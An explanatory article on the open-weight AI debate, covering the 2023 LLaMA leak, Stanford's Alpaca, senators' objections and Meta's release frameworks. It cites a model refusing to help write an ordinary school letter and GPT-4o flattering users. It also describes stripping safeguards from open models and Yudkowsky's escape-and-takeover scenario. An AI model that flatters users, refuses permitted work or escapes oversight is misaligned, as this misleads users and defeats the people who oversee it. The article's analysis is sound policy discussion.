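# Open model weights and the divide between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

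## What open weights are and what the two camps disagree about

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether developers of powerful models should publish the weights. Commentators often describe this as a fight between safety advocates, who fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and accelerationists, who want AI to progress faster.

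### Weights and what people can do with them

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained in July 2026 that during training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers as the model takes in vast amounts of text, until the model can predict and eventually produce text like a person's. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison.

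A customer of a closed service sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. A customer who has the weights can run the model privately, so sensitive data never leaves the premises. Researchers can study the model's internal workings to try to explain its behaviour, which is called interpretability. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples, to handle a neglected minority language or draft legal documents, for instance. Some closed services offer fine-tuning too, but on the developer's machines and under the developer's rules.

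Hardware limits what people can do with open weights. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device and others need specialised machines. Few individuals could run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, so most would rent access from a hosting company, which need not be the model's developer.

People often call these models "open source", but most are less open than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* reported that, under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The release-candidate text of the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* also requires developers to supply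 the code used to produce the weights and information about the training data. Llama meets neither requirement, because Meta attaches licence restrictions and withholds its training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia as examples that qualify, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in between.

The distinction matters for science because nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone. It matters much less for misuse, because repurposing a model requires the weights but not the training data, and licence terms are a weak barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The dispute therefore centres on the moment when the weights become downloadable, whatever else the developer publishes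 with them.

### What a release changes

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when the paper appeared. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

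A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint product of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Waiting has some value because it keeps both options available, but how much depends on what others do. If a comparable model is already public, holding back protects very little, which is why so much of the argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow.

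Developers who publish a model's weights also lose the ability to see how people use it. The operator of a closed service can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and cut off an account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and often cannot trace an incident back to anyone. This also makes it hard for researchers to measure where open models go and what harm they do, so confident claims that the models are safe or dangerous rest on little data. Özcan and colleagues conceded in July 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred, but argued that this did not prove open models were safe. A critic can fairly reply that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any new technology.

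Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate software that a user can leave out. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training can undo them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that people had explicitly retrained to lack safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, even if no one intends it to.

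Closed models have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since users regularly find prompts that get past their refusals. Safeguards are easier to remove from open models, however, and no one can respond afterwards. One comparatively good defence for open models is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this at up to ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though the model may also miss some useful knowledge. Size offers some protection too, because retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues note that this limits the risk to well-resourced actors, at least until one of them publishes the altered copy.

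The benefits come from the same lack of central control. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's actual behaviour. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, the highest level of general ability at the time. Open weights also lower costs, because companies can build on a finished model instead of training their own and hosts compete to serve it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic facing cheaper, customisable rivals from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. No single firm can withdraw access to an open model or dictate what people may do with it. Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts much of this, although the company does not publish the weights of its main models. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls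 open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

### Safety advocates and accelerationists

Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that society should constrain its development or release to prevent this. They have no formal membership or agreed programme. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account of the field, draws on earlier work that describes a community with a common concern about catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping funders. Its members disagree about strategy. Some want all frontier development to stop. Others defend a plan for the more careful companies to build powerful AI as fast as they can, to gain time for safety work before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, attacks this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). *Superintelligence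 Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing weights has clear benefits and can even help safety research, but that publishing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

Accelerationists hold that faster AI progress is good and that constraints on it do more harm than the risks they address. The best-known strand is the online movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos. An early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, builds its case from thermodynamics and evolution, though many people who want fast progress have no interest in the thermodynamics. The notes argue that competition among many different actors finds useful things better than central control does, because no regulator can model such a complex system and heavy regulation suppresses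 the variety that adaptation depends on. Open weights fit this argument because they multiply the number of people experimenting. But the notes take no position on weights, and the same trust in markets would also support letting a company keep its weights secret.

Definitions of accelerationism can include a position on open weights. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written from the safety side, describes accelerationism as opposition to restrictions on the development "or proliferation" of AI. Under that definition, supporting open release is part of being an accelerationist, and someone who favors fast progress but accepts limits on releasing weights hardly counts as one.

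The deepest disagreement is about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the premises of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Andreessen rejects predictions of AI wiping out humanity as untestable and extraordinary. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which an AI being trained on internet-connected computers finds a security hole, escapes, improves itself unobserved and kills everyone. None of these steps requires published weights, so a safety advocate who accepts the scenario could consistently regard open models as a side issue, and at least one does. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants frontier development stopped because of AI that improves itself inside the leading laboratories, but sees no need to ban open weights. The author discloses a job at a company that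 serves such models, which is a reason for caution about the conclusion but does not invalidate the argument.

Several writers reject the idea of two camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) is mainly about a different dispute, between researchers who study present harms such as bias and those who study future uncontrollable AI. It lists the risk from open models as one of many separate axes of disagreement, and counts e/acc, the open-source community and large technology companies among many distinct groups. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing voices. Neither account settles whether there are two camps on open weights, because people with many different philosophies can still divide into two sides on a single issue.

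### Five questions that people run together

"Should AI be open?" combines at least five questions. One is whether developers should release the models they have today, and the answer depends heavily on what those models can do. For models too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Because the models developers have change over time, someone who supported release in 2023 and opposed it in 2026 may have held the same principle throughout.

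Much stronger models are a separate matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicting that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise". It also reports a poll in which AI experts split over banning future open models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. Those who favour a limit usually want a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability above which a developer should withhold the weights or release them only under conditions. There may be little time to settle on one. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

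Another choice is between banning and testing. A ban rules out a class of models regardless of what they can do, while pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside can use it and bases the decision on the results. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban". But a compulsory test with a threshold is a ban on every model that fails, and a serious test of an open model has to include versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. If developers cannot make safeguards last, a strict enough test could keep every very capable model closed.

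Disagreements about liability divide people along other lines. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, trains away its refusals and republishes it, and a third person uses that copy to commit a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be held responsible. Holding the original developer liable gives it a reason to test carefully, but also makes it responsible for acts it could neither see nor stop. If only the person who modified the model is liable, victims may be left with a claim against an anonymous account holder in another country.

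Finally, people disagree about whether the developer's country matters. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Hedlin argues for release on safety grounds, saying the United States should make safer open models a national priority or it will cede the global ecosystem to China. Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. China's position is unsettled. Webster points out that Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026 and, in the same speech, called for "security and controllability". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open models as a problem that all countries share, because the risks cross borders wherever the developer is based.

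### What each picture predicts

If the divide is sharp, people split into the same two groups on all five questions, and you can guess someone's other four answers from one. Bristow and colleagues call this division of opinions into mutually exclusive groups "ideological sorting." If positions overlap, safety advocates and accelerationists agree on some of the questions, and a person's allies change with the question.

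| Question | A sharp divide predicts | Overlapping positions predict |
|---|---|---|
| Release today's models? | Safety advocates oppose it, accelerationists support it | Many in both camps support it |
| Release much stronger ones? | The same two sides, unchanged | Some accelerationists accept limits |
| Ban or test? | Safety advocates want bans, accelerationists reject any compulsory rule | People in both camps reject bans and accept testing |
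| Who is liable for modified copies? | Safety advocates say the developer, accelerationists say the modifier | Both camps split, often by commercial interest |
| Does the developer's country matter? | Each camp judges American and Chinese releases alike | Rivalry with China divides both camps |

Some disputes since 2023 test these predictions better than others. The two camps can easily agree about a weak model because little is at stake, so their positions on much stronger models are more informative. Financial interests also make positions harder to interpret. Companies that sell closed access benefit from limits on open weights, and companies that host or build on open models benefit from the absence of limits, whatever they believe about catastrophe. The strongest evidence comes from people who argue against their employer's apparent interest or their camp's expected position.

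## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. LLaMA was weak by later standards, so the reactions to it are only partial evidence of whether safety advocates and accelerationists form two fixed sides. But the leak led people to state publicly their views on a capable model that its developer could no longer take back.

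### The release and the leak

Meta's executives had argued about the release beforehand, The New York Times (2023) reported that December. The researchers in Paris who had built the model wanted to publish it, but the company's legal and policy teams objected because they thought Meta would be blamed if people with bad intentions used it. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that openness could attract scrutiny from regulators who were already targeting Meta. Zuckerberg wanted to release a project quickly after the success of ChatGPT, and he went ahead.

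Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, described a compromise between publishing the weights and keeping them. Academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industry laboratories could apply for access, Meta would decide case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which held back work on problems such as bias and false information. The vetting seems to have been light. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Meta had sent the weights "to seemingly anyone with a .edu address" (*Import AI 319*, 2023). According to The New York Times, Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

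LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and the smaller ones mattered most for what followed. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. The largest version was competitive with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM and took about 21 days to train on 2,048 specialised chips.

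The files appeared on 4chan on 3 March as a torrent, which lets people download pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to an official copy, compared it with the leaked files and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, 2023). Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, said in an interview transcript posted online (Presser, 2023) that the leaker had accidentally left a personal download link from Meta among the files. Presser shared the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser said, a full copy was available on a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code page for the model, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*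 (2023).

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. In VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023), it said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still let it "balance responsibility and openness". On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta demanded that the code-sharing site GitHub take down Presser's download page, and GitHub applied Meta's notice (2023) to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a business that depends on open models, cautioned users against uploading the weights. These steps made LLaMA somewhat harder to find, but existing copies still worked.

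### Alpaca and other derived models

Within weeks, people were running LLaMA on hardware Meta had not planned for. *Runaway LLaMA* (2023), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the programmer Simon Willison had run the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user, turned the same version into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so BasedGPT may not have depended on the leak.

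The best-known model derived from LLaMA was Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. The Stanford team did so for less than $600. They took 175 human-written instructions and answers and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a closed model, to generate 52,000 more in the same style, which cost under $500. Then they fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight chips, for under $100. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89. The judges were the five student authors and the test was small, as the team acknowledged. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than OpenAI's model.

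The low price is a little misleading. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who led the project, said that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA itself. Someone without the weights would first have had to pay for a base model of similar quality, but adding the missing behaviour, useful or harmful, was cheap for anyone who had them.

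Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's data and training recipe but held back its weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They accepted that the recipe could help bad actors but judged that the benefit to research was greater. They also judged that the recipe was so simple that, once it was public, releasing the data and weights would add little further risk. This is an early argument from marginal risk, and it works only if publishing the recipe was justified.

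Stanford shut its public demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. According to a New York Times report reprinted in May by the NZ Herald (2023), Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya had got the system to explain how to dispose of a dead body undetected and to write in support of Hitler's views. In a private chat, Doumbouya compared distributing the technology to "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Hashimoto told the Times that the team had grown more concerned about misuse outside research. The code stayed online, and 2,400 people had already copied it.

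### Warnings and welcome

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who also works on catastrophic AI risk, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and added, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." Among the early reactions, his comes closest to the picture of a safety advocate opposing release.

Clark is harder to classify. At the end of February he had offered to bet $100 that the weights would reach a torrent site within six months. He called Meta's approach a "race to the bottom" from maximum control to maximum spread, and noted that people who work on AI governance worry that more copies of poorly understood models give someone more chances to find a dangerous ability. But he also wrote that he was not claiming the release was "necessarily bad" and that he expected a lot of great science from it. CyberScoop quoted the warnings but left out the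 qualification, which made Clark, an ambivalent competitor of Meta's, look like a plain opponent.

Other safety advocates focused on different issues. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, concluded in its newsletter that developers did not yet have good ways to share models securely, and suggested encrypting weights or hiding a marker in each copy to identify leakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to Alpaca, reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* (2023), was mostly about business. He said that a company selling wide access to a closed model lets competitors use its outputs to nearly clone it, and that if the company blocked them from selling the clones, the clones would end up on BitTorrent.

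The people who welcomed the leak mostly wanted to use the model or feared a monopoly. Di Ferrante called open systems "a net good" because they stop OpenAI and a few others from being the only suppliers. Presser looked forward to a private assistant on every laptop. He could imagine language models phoning elderly people all day to trick them out of their bank details, but he still expected the benefits to exceed the harms by at least ten to one. Neither argument depends on accelerationist philosophy, though accelerationists would accept both.

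Stella Biderman, who directed the open-model laboratory EleutherAI, objected to the leak because she thought it would discourage openness. She told The Verge that people would be less willing to release technology if others ignored the terms on which they shared it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

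The leak is strong evidence that a developer cannot share weights with thousands of people and keep them from everyone else. Meta tried this, and the weights leaked within about a week. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, thought a leak very likely once thousands had access, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose each of 4,000 recipients independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking. The chance that all of them keep the files private is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 percent. With 20 recipients it would be about 98 percent. So the leak does not count against sharing weights with a small team, or against letting outsiders use a model on the developer's machines. However, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some research on bias and safety requires the weights themselves, which the second option does not provide. Markers of the kind the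 Center for AI Safety proposed might deter some people, but the person who leaked LLaMA did so despite having received an individual download link.

### The senators' letter and its critics

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Zuckerberg. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which had heard testimony from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three weeks earlier. They mainly alleged that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment. They wrote that Meta had put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors "without much discernable forethought, preparation, or safeguards".

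The senators were worried about fraud, spam, malware, harassment, invasions of privacy and obscene material involving children. They did not mention AI escaping human control or helping to build weapons of mass destruction, so they were not safety advocates in the sense used here. They also gave a paragraph to the case for openness, accepting that outside researchers could find flaws and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. They concluded that closed models were easier to update and control "at least at this stage".

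Clark's bet and the internal dispute at Meta, which became public only later, both support the senators' charge that the leak was foreseeable. The senators also pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. This comparison is weaker evidence because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had never trained to refuse, and downloaders could have removed such training anyway. The senators also cited Alpaca's troubling answers as a reason for its removal, which Hashimoto's account partly confirms.

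They put nine questions to Meta and asked for answers by 15 June. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent a leak, and what it had changed since. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through an online service or a restricted environment on its own machines. Another question was whether Meta had guidelines for withholding a model that was very large or highly capable at particular tasks, which is close to asking for a capability threshold. Two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data and had little to do with the leak.

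Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat (2023) but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter part of a "politics of intimidation". He argued that the senators were threatening Meta without proposing a law, and predicted that lawmakers would pressure the companies that host open models until they had regulated open source without formally doing so. His charge has some merit, because the senators did remind Zuckerberg that Meta was under a Federal Trade Commission consent decree. But legislators routinely send companies pointed questions, and the senators did not demand a change in policy in theirs.

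William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now", though he did not want to feed conspiracy theories. He offered no evidence for this. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, called the letter misguided and warned of handing the technology to a few companies. He had a clear commercial interest in open models, but he had also helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and he said spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages.

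Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, did not fit the stereotype of either camp. He urged the government and AI researchers to develop rules for everyone who builds or uses large models, but he also supported the release of LLaMA, which he did not consider "an unacceptable risk". One of his reasons was that LLaMA had far fewer parameters than the largest closed models. Parameter count is a poor guide to capability, since LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests, although by June OpenAI had the much stronger GPT-4. His better reason was that the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute had since released an open model he considered superior to LLaMA, so withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference to the spread of such models. That was true in June, but it does not show that the leak had added nothing in March.

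### Predicted harms and recorded ones

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who belong to neither camp, proposed treating the leak as a test. They wrote in March 2023 that slightly weaker open models had been available for years, and that apart from a research study they knew of no documented case of anyone using one maliciously. If no reports appeared in the months after the leak of LLaMA, a better model, they thought people should reconsider the risk. They argued that the hard part of spreading disinformation is getting people to see and believe it, and that writing it was already cheap. They declined to say whether developers should publish weights.

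They thought the same might be true of spam, but their argument there was weaker. It relied on a paper's claim that scammers deliberately write implausible messages to pick out the most gullible victims, and they later added a note that field research in Nigeria contradicted this claim. They also thought the biggest threat was personalised conversation, which can persuade people more effectively than a mass mailing and is close to what Ladish had warned about.

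Events have mostly supported those who doubted the warnings about disinformation. Lawfare notes that several analyses of the 2024 elections found fears of a wave of AI-driven disinformation largely overblown. Much of the deception still came from crude video edits and manipulated headlines, although foreign actors did use generative AI to try to influence the American vote. These analyses cover AI in general, so they are only weak evidence about LLaMA. The abuses that people tied to LLaMA and its offshoots in the first months were real but mostly minor: hate speech from BasedGPT, ugly answers from Alpaca, and the automated Tinder conversations that the senators mentioned.

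Fraud and malware are much harder to assess, because Meta could not trace them to copies of LLaMA. Even a complete record of misuse would not show whether open release is safe, because a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 could do only limited damage, and a stronger one might do far more. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, seems to have recognised this. In May 2023, she told MIT Technology Review (2023) that openness was the right thing to do "right now", and that she did not know whether Meta would keep that strategy for the next five years.

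## Meta's case for open release and its later limits

On 18 July 2023, two months after Pineau declined to promise that Meta would stay open, the company released Llama 2, the successor to the leaked model, and allowed businesses as well as researchers to use it. Anyone who accepted the licence could download versions with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a rule that affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. Nobody could use Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative objected that month to calling such a model open source, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* noted.

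Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, and Meta presented it as the first frontier-level open model. Meta also dropped the ban on using outputs to train other models. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". It remains the fullest statement of why a company would give away such an expensive model.

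### Zuckerberg's argument in 2024

Zuckerberg began his argument with Unix, an operating system that large technology companies once developed in rival closed versions. Linux, a free alternative, eventually displaced most of those versions because so many people improved it. He expected AI to develop the same way.

Zuckerberg's first reason for wanting this was Meta's experience with Apple. Meta reaches much of its audience through iPhones, and he complained that Apple taxed developers, imposed arbitrary rules and blocked features Meta wanted to ship. If AI models became the next platform and rivals owned them, Meta would be in the same position again. This is a good reason for Meta to have its own model, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing it, since a closed model would make Meta just as independent.

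His case for publishing was that openness makes improvement cheaper. He argued that if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would write tools for it, adapt chips to it or find ways to run it at lower cost, and Llama would fall behind as the closed versions of Unix had. He pointed to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta shared its server and data centre designs, and said that Meta had saved billions of dollars when suppliers standardised on them. The comparison works well for the software and hardware around a model but less well for the weights. Thousands of programmers can each correct a few lines of Linux and combine their corrections, but there is no equally reliable way to combine thousands of fine-tuned copies into one better model.

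Zuckerberg also denied that Meta was giving away much. He argued that competition was so intense that rivals would soon have something similar. Meta made its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so publishing its best weights would not undercut its business as it would OpenAI's. Cheap and plentiful AI would make Meta's apps more useful and its competitors' products harder to sell. This reasoning was sound in 2024, but it depended on Meta not selling models.

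On safety, he separated unintentional harm, such as bad medical advice or a system that pursues its goals in ways its operators never wanted, from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would be safer against the first because many people could examine them, as with open-source software. For misuse, he proposed comparing a model with what someone could quickly find through a search engine, a version of marginal risk. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, but argued that governments and large companies, with far more computing power, could use the same models to keep those individuals in check. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal the weights. Meta made a similar case that year in its filing to the US government's inquiry into open weights.

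### Concentrated control as the greater danger

Zuckerberg wrote in the same essay that openness would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already made this his main argument. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear that would lead governments to regulate open models out of existence. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants before long. He argued that if a few companies in California and China owned all the assistants, they would control what everyone read, which would harm democracy and smaller languages and cultures. He compared the need for many assistants with the need for a free and varied press.

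LeCun's conclusion also relied on his judgement that language models lacked real planning and any grasp of the physical world. He therefore thought fears of their taking over were far-fetched. Someone can share his worry about monopoly and still reject his conclusion. If the next generation of models could help an amateur make a pathogen, a monopoly in AI assistants might be the smaller problem. Governments can also limit monopolies through competition law or publicly funded models, though no later owner or government can easily take back open weights.

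Zuckerberg turned this argument into a general theory of safety in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published for Meta on 10 August 2026. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applied the same reasoning to computer security, business and AI itself, and concluded that many systems with different goals would check one another. He thought the most dangerous scenario was a laboratory that trained powerful models and kept them for itself, even if it gave responsible-sounding reasons.

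This directly contradicts safety advocates who want developers to withhold models above a capability threshold. But the courtroom example favours the argument, because opposing lawyers do the same kind of work under a judge and each side can answer the other. Someone who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it and then develop, test and manufacture a treatment. Zuckerberg partly recognised this imbalance when he called for faster approval of new medicines and tighter control of dangerous physical materials.

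The theory also does not clearly require open weights. Meta plans to offer its assistants free to billions of people, which would spread the technology widely even if Meta kept the weights on its own machines. The better argument for open weights is that they let people change what a model will do, instead of leaving that decision to whoever runs the service. Zuckerberg, for example, complained that a leading model had refused to help write a letter to prospective school parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

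### Whether scrutiny works as it does for software

When a researcher finds a security flaw in an open-source web server, the maintainers fix the code and publish a new version. The flaw mainly endangers the people who run the server, so they have every reason to install the update. An attacker gains nothing by keeping an old copy on a private machine.

Some flaws in AI models work in much the same way. If researchers discover that hidden text on a web page can make an open model leak its user's passwords, the developer can train a better version, and users will want it. The fix may be slow and incomplete, because developers must retrain the model instead of correcting a line of code, and looking at billions of numbers reveals much less than reading a program does. But the users' interests match everyone else's, so Zuckerberg's comparison roughly holds.

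Scrutiny fails when the flaw is that the model will help with something terrible. A user who wants that help will prefer the flawed version, and anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it after a safer one is published. More people may also learn from a public report of the flaw which version to keep. Scrutiny therefore helps most with the unintentional harms on Zuckerberg's list and least with deliberate misuse, the harm that most worries critics of open weights.

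Zuckerberg argued in the August 2026 essay that open-source systems are more secure partly because people can "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". This doesn't answer the concern about misuse, because nobody can patch an old model that an attacker already has. He also argued that defenders can use the same models to repair the systems that attackers would target, and said that companies including Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during security incidents. If defenders fix those vulnerabilities first, the old model becomes much less useful to the attacker. Researchers can also use published weights to learn how to make the next generation safer.

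How well this works depends on the kind of harm. Software owners can sometimes install a fix within hours, but many hospitals, utilities and small firms take far longer, and an attacker needs only one unpatched target. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Zuckerberg wrote that misuse of chemistry and biology had been rare for decades and that, if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a closed service, but with open weights the adjustment could apply only to later models.

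### The conditions Meta attached

Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, three months before his essay, he said that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in kind and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. He also said that the economic decision would become harder if the model itself became the product.

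Meta (2025) put the safety condition in writing that February, in its Frontier AI Framework, which followed commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Staff first described "threat scenarios", such as an AI breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, and then tested how much a model would help someone carry them out. The result determined what happened next:

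| Level | What the model does | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |
| High | Gives significant help towards a scenario without enabling it | Not release it until the risk falls to moderate |
| Moderate | Gives no significant help | Release it |

Many safety advocates had asked for capability thresholds like these, and Meta, the best-known corporate champion of open weights, set them while still intending to keep publishing models. But the thresholds were loose. Meta acknowledged that testing could not yet provide definitive numbers for "significant" help, so senior managers would make the final judgement. An outcome also counted only if it was "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools. If a rival had already published a model capable of the network attack, Meta could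 argue that its own, equally dangerous model added nothing, and if every developer reasoned this way, each release would help to justify the next.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor, closed much of this gap by taking into account what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". It also added loss of human control as a third area of risk. The labels became softer, however, with "stop development" changed to "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The practical change was smaller than the new wording suggests, because the old framework already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing the danger.

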